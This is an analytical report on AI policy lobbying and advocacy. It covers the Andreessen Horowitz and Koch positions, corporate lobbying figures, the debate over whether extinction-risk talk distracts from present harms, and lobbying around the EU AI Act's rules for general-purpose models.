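Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, turned the argument about small firms into a political programme. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) uses "Little Tech" to mean technology start-ups, as opposed to established "Big Tech" companies. They describe a cycle of regulatory capture in which a start-up grows until it dominates its market, then enters politics and helps to write rules that its next challenger can't afford to follow. They call bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, and promise to support politicians who back Little Tech and oppose those who don't, regardless of party or any other issue. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025) explains the firm's position that government should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the development of models.

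Andreessen Horowitz manages $90 billion, according to *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026). When White House officials and senior Republican aides are considering a move on AI, they regularly call the firm before anyone else outside government. In 2025 it also backed Leading the Future, a $100 million election-spending network described in Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025).

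Critics object that Andreessen Horowitz also has money in the large companies it warns about. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Andreessen sat on Meta's board while his firm invested in OpenAI and Mistral. He is still on the board, and the firm has also backed Elon Musk's xAI, according to the Revolving Door Project (2026), which campaigns against corporate influence in government. By April 2026 the start-up coalition, the American Innovators Network (2026), also had some large partners, including Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a 49% stake. *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that Scale AI had hired 44 lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, one fewer than Google (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026).

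Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, noticed that the agenda includes a complaint about regulators who stop large companies from buying start-ups. He argues in Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington* that this defends "the right for Big Tech to take over Little Tech firms". A venture capital firm makes much of its money when a start-up sells itself to a bigger company or goes public, so it has a reason to defend such sales whether or not they help competition.

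Andreessen Horowitz could reply that OpenAI was once a start-up, and that its business is investing in companies before they grow large. Its interests don't make its argument false, since some start-ups do lack lawyers. Those interests matter most when start-ups and large companies want different things. A law that burdened only the largest developers should appeal to Little Tech, but the firm campaigned against SB 1047, which the bill's supporters presented as such a law. Start-ups that rely on large open-source models had their own reason to oppose the bill, and so did anyone with shares in OpenAI, so the firm's opposition doesn't show which interest it put first.

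### What companies spend on lobbying

Eight of the largest technology, social media and AI companies spent $71 million on lobbying the federal government in 2025, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. That total leaves out Amazon and Apple, which spent $4.6 million and $2.7 million in the last quarter alone, as reported in Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The table gives Issue One's figures for the companies most involved in AI, except for Anthropic's, which comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

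| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | Up about 8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | Up nearly 12% |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | Down 2% |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | Nearly eight times as much |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | Up more than 330% |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | Up about 70% |

Lobbying spending by the AI specialists has kept rising. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

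These sums cover every subject on which a company lobbies, including children's online safety, patents and, for TikTok's owner, whether the app could stay in the country. Counts that try to isolate AI have other problems. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts fees to outside lobbying firms for AI work at almost $130 million in 2025. That figure includes the whole fee even when a firm worked on several issues, and it leaves out the companies' own staff. The same article lists $1 million in spending by Andreessen Horowitz in 2025. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) gives $1.44 million for the first half of that year alone, based on the investment firm's own reports. The total is higher partly because those reports also covered digital assets.

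POGO notes that some of these companies favour more oversight of AI. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, largely to protect its members' copyright from AI companies. Tanglis and O'Grady found that companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hiring of AI lobbyists, but that share includes both businesses that sell AI and businesses that want protection from it.

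### The Koch network

Koch's organisations oppose AI regulation, as they do most other regulation. Dembicki reviewed strategy plans, corporate communications and comments to the government for *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*, published by DeSmog, a news site that investigates the fossil fuel industry. In March 2025 Americans for Prosperity, a political group Koch created, wrote to the officials preparing President Trump's AI Action Plan. It complained that more than 800 state proposals to regulate AI were "couched in fear of the technology", and asked the administration to "clear the red tape" for companies that could supply power to data centres.

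Koch could profit from this because data centres would buy electricity from power stations that burn natural gas, and his company's real estate arm has begun building data centres itself. The documents show what the network asked for and how it might benefit, but they don't establish its motive. Koch was funding arguments against regulation long before his company began building data centres.

The network's spending on AI is unknown. Americans for Prosperity spent more than $157 million on the 2024 elections and $20 million on a campaign for Trump's 2025 tax law, but neither sum was for AI policy specifically. The Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation has given Mercatus millions of dollars, but Dembicki doesn't say how much of that was for work on AI.

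### Why both camps can claim to be outspent

Much of the acceleration-focused camp's money is hidden. Alliance for the Future doesn't have to name its donors, and the American Innovators Network lists its partners without saying what each one pays. Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign without having to disclose who paid for it, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Fees for lobbyists' advice can also stay private. The lobbying firm Forbes Tate helps TurbineOne, an AI defence company, with its messaging, but the fee isn't public because Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for it. Bloomberg Government calls the full sum impossible to quantify.

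In 2024, Alliance for the Future complained that its opponents were well funded. In October 2026, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The figures for 2025 can support either complaint. Coefficient Giving made about $400 million in grants on AI risk, more than five times the $71 million that the eight companies spent on lobbying. But if 2% of those grants paid for direct lobbying, the companies spent about nine times as much on lobbying as the $8 million from the grants.

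Neither comparison means much. Coefficient's grants pay for a lot of technical research, which AI companies can also use. The companies' $71 million covers many subjects besides AI and excludes their advertising, gifts to think tanks and donations to super PACs.

Comparing the groups that opposed and supported one California bill, AB 1064, is slightly fairer. Among the opponents, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each spent nearly $200,000 on lobbying the state's legislature in the first half of 2025, CCIA spent $60,000 and the American Innovators Network spent $40,000, according to Lima-Strong. Together, the four spent almost $500,000. Two supporters, Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California, spent about $95,000 between them. These totals include lobbying on other bills, and the two supporters were worried about children's safety, not extinction.

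### A think tank with donors from both camps

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank in Washington, takes money from funders who disagree about AI risk. Its own list of major supporters includes Coefficient Giving, Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, Stand Together Trust (part of the Koch network), Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list doesn't include amounts or dates.

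Much of the foundation's work would please an acceleration-focused donor. Its chief economist, Samuel Hammond, testified to a House committee that "tearing down the regulation and bureaucracy" was essential to American industry, according to the Revolving Door Project. Its energy director wants faster environmental permits for data centres. Jon Askonas, a senior fellow there, sits on the board of Alliance for the Future.

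Other projects fit the priorities of risk-focused donors. In early 2026, staff at the Foundation for American Innovation (2026) proposed a framework for deciding who gets access to AI's most advanced hacking abilities and a system for reporting incidents involving AI agents. They also worked on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from buying the parts of a dangerous virus. The foundation and two other groups Coefficient has funded, the Horizon Institute and the Center for a New American Security, together run a network for people who work on AI policy.

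We can't conclude that each donor paid for the work it wanted, because the donors' interests overlap too much. Coefficient also wants faster economic growth, and launched a $120 million fund for it in March 2025 (Berger and Reid, 2025, *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*). Its grants to the foundation could have paid for the same kind of permitting reform that Koch's network supports. Alternatively, the foundation may have hired people with varied opinions and attracted donors who each liked some of them.

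The foundation lets its staff disagree in public and generally takes no position of its own. That probably makes it easier to accept money from both sides, because no donor has to endorse everything the foundation's scholars recommend. To find out whether money shaped a particular paper, a legislator would need to know the size, date and purpose of each grant, not just the donors' names.

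## Has the argument over catastrophe crowded out present harms?

Risk-focused and acceleration-focused groups argue mostly with each other, and present-harms groups complain that this leaves too little room for harms that have already happened. They say that attention, legislative time and money are limited, so whatever goes to extinction risk is lost to work on discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this "the Distraction Argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Many present-harms groups also say that talk of extinction helps the largest AI companies.

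### The argument

The complaint became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four objected within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

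Gebru runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a present-harms group. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender later accused corporate laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators' attention to imaginary dangers. Their Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, lists wrongful arrests, wage theft and housing discrimination among AI's real harms. It also says that language models cannot reason. That claim is now hard to defend, but a person can believe AI is very capable and still think legislators neglect wrongful arrests.

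The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) explains how warnings of extinction might help the companies that build AI:

1. A warning that a product could end the world makes the product sound extraordinarily powerful.
2. Investors and customers want powerful products, so the warning attracts money.
3. Governments start to see AI as an arms race with China and support their own companies.
4. The debate shrinks to whether AI should go faster or slower, and questions such as whether nurses should help decide how hospitals use AI drop out.

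*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal links in arguments like this one. ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the warnings, without one having caused the other. More investment also needn't mean less concern about present harms, because those harms damage companies' brands. These objections weaken the first three steps more than the fourth, since a debate can become too narrow even if nobody profits from it.

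Calling catastrophic risk a "distraction" also assumes that it doesn't deserve the attention it gets. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% will think it deserves a lot of legislators' time, even if other subjects get less. Whether concern about extinction reduces concern about present harms is a separate question that researchers can test.

### Public attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A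 control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. As intended, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as hard to explain by chance.

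| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| 2 | Seriousness | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Seriousness | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, so reading about extinction may have made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not reappear in the third experiment, whose estimate for seriousness is compatible with a change between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4. In every group, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential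 ones.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Five headlines in a survey can't show the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could rate both kinds of risk as high, but an editor with limited space has to choose between stories. A newspaper story about extinction may replace one about a wrongful arrest, and the study couldn't measure that effect because its control group read nothing. The participants were also members of the public, not editors or legislators. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself claimed only that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

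Risk-focused groups also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. *From paperclips to bombs*, an analysis of online discussions in one community worried about AI risk, found that emphasis had already shifted towards tangible risks after ChatGPT's release. Most authors in that community wrote about the whole range of risks, so the shift did not come from a split into rival factions.

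### Legislative time

Crowding out is more likely in a legislature, because a committee that spends a morning on extinction can't spend it on hiring software. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, made this argument in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). Policymakers who bring in people to discuss speculative risks, she said, "are actually losing time" on problems that have testable solutions. Hendrix recalled that Chuck Schumer, at one of his Senate forums on AI, had asked each guest to estimate the probability of doom. Hendrix believed the guests included Janet Haven of Data & Society, a research institute that studies AI's present effects. If so, Haven had to spend some of her time at the forum on the other camp's question.

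Counting hearings and bills by subject, before and after the spring of 2023, would be a good test of the claim that catastrophe has distracted from present harms. A raw total, such as the 700 state AI bills that Chilson and Smith counted in early 2025, can't settle the matter because it could rise while the share about discrimination fell. The fate of individual proposals is weaker evidence, but it mostly counts against the claim. Senator Blumenthal's licensing plan never became a bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. That year Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent, and California adopted its first rules for companion chatbots. A stricter chatbot bill failed after technology companies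 lobbied against it.

A list of laws leaves out bills that nobody had time to draft, and there are signs that governments' attention shifted from present harms toward catastrophic risk. In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles that Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* called on the government to enforce. By the following summer, the White House was announcing voluntary promises from AI companies, which Hanna and Bender thought hinted at "theoretical apocalyptic threats instead of emphasizing real ones". In November 2023 the British government held an international summit at Bletchley Park, mainly about the dangers of the most advanced models.

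But President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as catastrophic risks. Congress never turned the Blueprint into law, but it had also failed to pass a general privacy law in the years before extinction became a common subject in Washington. Enthusiasm for AI may have drawn more attention away from present harms than the argument over catastrophe did. A bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024, and Frazier (2024) noted in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the roadmap made headlines for its focus on innovation.

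### Money

Present-harms groups are right that they have less money. In November 2023 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. In October 2025 ten foundations led by MacArthur and the Omidyar Network pledged another $500 million over five years, under the name Humanity AI. That averages $100 million a year, a quarter of the roughly $400 million that Coefficient Giving alone granted for AI risk in 2025. Even without the $157 million that went to technical safety research, Coefficient's grants were more than twice Humanity AI's yearly average.

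These totals are only a rough guide to the gap. Humanity AI also pays for work on education and culture, so present-harms groups will get only part of its money. The foundations make grants outside the joint pledges too, and donors other than Coefficient support risk-focused groups.

A gap in funding doesn't show that one side took money from the other. If Moskovitz and Tuna had never worried about AI risk, they would probably have given the money to causes like the others they fund, such as work on malaria and farm animals, not to AI Now. The big pledges for public-interest work came after the extinction warnings of 2023. Those warnings may have helped attract the money, although ChatGPT's popularity could have done so without them.

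Academic conferences also still publish research on present harms. Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,959 papers purely about AI ethics, which in their classification mostly means present harms, and 2,874 purely about AI safety. The comparison omits the safety research that laboratories publish on their own websites, so it probably understates safety work.

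The funding complaint is more convincing when it concerns people's time. Ahmed told Hendrix that the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grantmaker, had paid for some computer science professors to skip a term's teaching and work on AI safety. A professor who does that can't spend the same term studying biased hiring software. In the same discussion, Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society said that non-profits linked to effective altruism spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked, "How much oxygen is that taking up?" Politico had reported where some of those fellows worked. A congressional office may have only one person who understands AI, so a fellow who knows mainly about catastrophic risk could change which AI issues the office notices, even without instruction from a donor.

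### Is AI safety a closed community?

Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton examined how the people worried about AI risk came to share their beliefs. They began the study in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money was flowing into the field, and published it in the journal First Monday in 2024 as *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They looked at four of the field's activities: careers advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

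They concluded that these activities sustain an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The study opens with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career in AI because of them, and keeps reading research posted there after joining a technology company. People like this student go on to work in companies, universities and policy organisations. A legislator who consults one expert from each might therefore hear the same community's opinion three times and mistake it for independent agreement.

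The study describes this community in detail but deliberately doesn't look closely at others, including the AI ethics researchers who criticise it, so it can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. The way the study was published suggests that critics have close networks too. Ahmed had previously worked at AI Now, according to Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP). The study appeared in a special issue for papers about power in AI, whose contributors reviewed one another's work. Several of the papers had struggled to find a publisher, and Metcalf, who co-edited the issue, said earlier reviewers had discouraged this kind of criticism. That may be true, but sympathetic reviewers are less likely to catch mistakes.

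Frazier cites the study but thinks the AI safety community is too international and professionally varied to dismiss as insular. However, he defines the community much more broadly, including people who fear that AI will worsen existing social or political problems, so it naturally looks diverse. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) give a better reason for doubt in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They reviewed mainly peer-reviewed safety research and found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems, so the people Ahmed studied don't represent everyone who works on safety.

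Other researchers accept much of the criticism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that the field relies on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check and challenge their claims. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that AI safety has responded to its critics by widening its scope to include more work on governance and on how AI behaves as part of larger systems.

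### When the two sides have worked together

Researchers on the two sides usually ignore each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to classify almost all of 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. About 95% did not engage with the other field, 59 tried to connect the two, and only 32 attacked the other field. Much of this silence is harmless, since a paper on measuring bias in loan decisions has little need to discuss extinction. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, but in their data about half of the researchers with at least two papers had worked on both ethics and safety topics.

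The two sides have more in common on policy than their arguments suggest. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, note that both distrust companies to regulate themselves and support many of the same proposals. An audit, for example, can look for both discrimination and dangerous abilities. Old grievances make cooperation harder, because some researchers suffered professionally for pointing out the harms of algorithms, often at companies that now invest in work on catastrophic risk.

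Some people tried to bring the camps together soon after the pause letter. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, a working group that included Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the Biden administration, agreed that present harms and uncertain future dangers both deserved urgent attention. Encode, which began as a youth campaign against unjust uses of algorithms, went further by signing its joint letter with the Future of Life Institute and then co-sponsoring SB 1047. This gave Encode a leading part in the year's most prominent state AI bill, whose risk-focused supporters gained a partner with a record on civil rights.

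The two sides have cooperated most broadly in opposing federal preemption, which threatened state laws on discrimination and chatbots as well as those on catastrophic risk. Each side could protect the laws it cared about without agreeing on which danger was greater. Writing a new law together is harder because they have to decide which harms it will cover and how much of a regulator's budget will go to each.

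## What happened when the camps met over the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the most comprehensive AI law in the world. In the United States, most of the opposition to strict AI rules has come from companies, investors and free-market groups. In Europe, the French, German and Italian governments joined the opposition because they wanted successful AI companies of their own. Digital-rights groups, which care mainly about present harms, and the risk-focused Future of Life Institute both wanted strict rules.

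The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each decide on amendments. The three institutions then negotiate a final text in closed meetings called trilogues.

### From uses to models

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and left most others alone. It had no rules for general-purpose AI models, which are hard to regulate this way because the same model may write poems for one customer and rank job applicants for another.

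When the governments took up the problem in 2022, France, which chaired the Council first, proposed some requirements for general-purpose AI that might be used for high-risk purposes. The Czech government, which chaired it next, wanted all the high-risk requirements to apply, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The Council's eventual position applied only some of them and left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, blamed a "lobby blitz" by American technology companies.

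ChatGPT made it urgent to decide how the Act should treat AI models with many uses. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the Parliament's work on the bill, proposed classifying as high-risk any system that wrote complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many harmless activities. In June the Parliament instead backed placing duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", which other companies can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

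Microsoft and OpenAI wanted the law to regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* documents. Most duties would then fall on whoever turned a model into a product. The main objection, given in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), is that a bias or security flaw in a model can spread to every product that relies on it, so exempting the developer leaves thousands of smaller companies and public agencies to find the flaws. On this view, rules for models protect small firms, whereas Andreessen Horowitz argues that they hurt "Little Tech". Both can be right, because start-ups that train their own models bear duties that don't apply to start-ups using somebody else's.

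### The revolt of November 2023

By October 2023 the negotiators were discussing tiers, with light duties for most foundation models and outside checks for the most capable. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* argues that such rules would not put open-source developers at a structural disadvantage. The talks broke down on 10 November, when France, backed by Germany and Italy, opposed any binding rules for foundation models and the Parliament's negotiators walked out.

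The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" in a joint paper. Agence Europe reported that developers would follow codes of conduct and publish information about their models, including the results of bias studies. Governments would introduce penalties only after systematic violations and a study of what had gone wrong. One parliamentary official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

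France had a young AI company, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared regulating foundation models to regulating the programming language C (quoted in Willison, 2023). Alliance for the Future made a similar comparison with C++ a few months later. Mistral also argued that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American AI, an argument that American groups could not use.

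Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022. That year, while still in office, he said Europe needed more regulation, even if its rules then differed from America's. In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which about 150 European companies warned that the Parliament's text would impose "disproportionate compliance costs". According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues, and his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, publicly told O that former officeholders should stay out of politics related to their old jobs.

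Aleph Alpha had similar access in Germany. Between June and November 2023, it met 12 times with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. It argued in its lobbying papers that the law should cover applications, not models, and the German government took up this argument.

The alliances differed from those in the United States. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, noted that France and Germany were unusually helpful to American technology firms and attributed this to their hopes for Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Europe's creative industries lobbied for the rules because they wanted to know whose work developers had used. Voss, who had resisted the broad high-risk category in March, now insisted on binding rules for models. In August, the Biden administration had asked European negotiators for changes, including a looser independence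 standard for the outside experts who check models. Two months later, it ordered American developers to report their own safety tests to the government.

In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied over the Act. Green MEPs asked the Commission to find out whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules, so the overlap doesn't establish that it was lobbying for Microsoft, though the overlap does weaken the claim that lighter rules would free Europe from American companies.

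### The December compromise

After 36 hours of talks in December 2023, negotiators agreed on two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. All developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, and follow EU copyright law, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

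The law presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as

6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on six trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. Regulators can check this figure before anyone uses the model, but it is a crude guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. The Commission can therefore designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and developers can argue that a model above it poses none.

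Corporate Europe Observatory called the deal a major victory for Big Tech. It complained that the deal dropped most of the binding duties Parliament had wanted, including checks on fundamental rights, and that only GPT-4 met the threshold in early 2024. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's founder, said it was "fine". But the three governments had asked for no binding rules on models and had to accept some. Risk-focused groups got a legal category for the most advanced models, with safety duties that no American law imposed at the time.

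### Did positions match interests?

Cédric O's change of mind fits the theory that people's views on regulation follow their financial interests, though ChatGPT was also released between his two statements. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, tested the theory on a larger group. They started with the 1,216 responses to the Commission's 2020 request for comments on its plans for AI. They removed those that were anonymous, from private citizens or from organisations outside the EU, which left 505.

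Respondents to the questionnaire rated the importance of six worries about AI, such as discrimination and danger to safety, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping. They used a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important), and the researchers averaged the answers. The table shows the average scores that their statistical model predicts for each type of organisation.

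| Type of organisation | Responses in the sample | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried and wanted laxer rules, as their interests would suggest, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology companies scored 4.06 on support for rules and other businesses scored 4.22, a difference that was not statistically significant. Financial interest alone would predict lower support from technology companies, because they had the most to lose.

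The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Predicted business support for mandatory rules fell from about 4.4 in countries with the weakest sectors to 4.1 in those with the strongest. This fits what happened in 2023, when governments with AI companies to protect led the opposition. However, the study measured what organisations said they wanted three years earlier, before Mistral existed, and none of the questions concerned general-purpose models. A company might also call human oversight "very important" in a questionnaire that doesn't mention its cost, then later fight the clause that requires it.

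### What the 86% figure can show

The best-known statistic about lobbying on the Act is that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Corporate Europe Observatory published the figure that November, so it leaves out the end of the year. The group counted 97 meetings, 84 with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff. The Observatory later put the corporate share for 2023 at 78%, without explaining the change.

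The Observatory explained its method more fully for the Parliament, where industry had 185 of 277 meetings, or 67%. Parltrack, a transparency project, collected MEPs' published records on 12 October 2023. The Observatory then picked out the meetings whose descriptions mentioned AI and sorted the lobbyists by type. The count treats short courtesy calls and long negotiations equally and leaves out unregistered meetings. "Industry" can also include companies that only use AI and disagree with Google.

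The Observatory is also an advocate, having campaigned for a stricter Act, and it wants lawmakers to exclude Big Tech from lobbying, as many have excluded tobacco companies. But it published the lobbying papers it obtained from the Swedish government, so readers can check its account. Its finding about access looks sound even at the lower figure of 78%. Businesses sent only 40% of the responses in the sample that Tallberg and colleagues studied, so they were much more prominent in private meetings than in an open consultation. Officials have good reasons to meet companies that must obey a law, but those reasons don't explain why they met academics only once.

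The Observatory went further in *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, saying that the three governments' change of position was "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying". A count of meetings can't establish that, though comparing what companies asked for with what they got is a somewhat better test.

| Issue | What companies wanted in 2023 | The 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for models | Mistral and Aleph Alpha: regulate only uses | Binding duties, light for most models |
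| A stricter top tier | Google: reject it | Included |
| Outside experts | Microsoft: remove references to them | Developers may test their own models |
| Copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft and Meta: no duty to disclose it | Developers must publish a summary of training content |
| Labels for AI output | Microsoft: only images, audio and video | Text as well, with exceptions |
| Deciding whether a system is high-risk | Many companies: let the provider decide | Providers may exempt systems that meet certain conditions |

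The companies won some of these disputes and lost others, so the claim that they captured the whole process is too strong. Google lost on the top tier and copyright despite its ten meetings. Mistral and Aleph Alpha probably achieved more by talking to their own governments, which a count of Commission meetings leaves out. Even a win doesn't prove influence, because a government may have wanted the same thing for its own reasons. The closest thing to direct evidence of influence comes from Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French start-up. After attending a dinner with President Macron, he wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next, though this is only his own account of his influence.

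### The Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail about general-purpose models to a Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025. Companies don't have to sign it. Those that refuse must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains.

Almost 400 organisations took part in drafting the AI Code of Practice. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that companies developing models also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. The other 350 or so organisations could submit questions to larger meetings and vote on them, but could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when officials said that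 only minor changes were still possible. Google complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers, who were outnumbered but each had more time with the drafters. The Commission denied any "structural favouring" and told Kroet, for *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that everyone had used the same channels.

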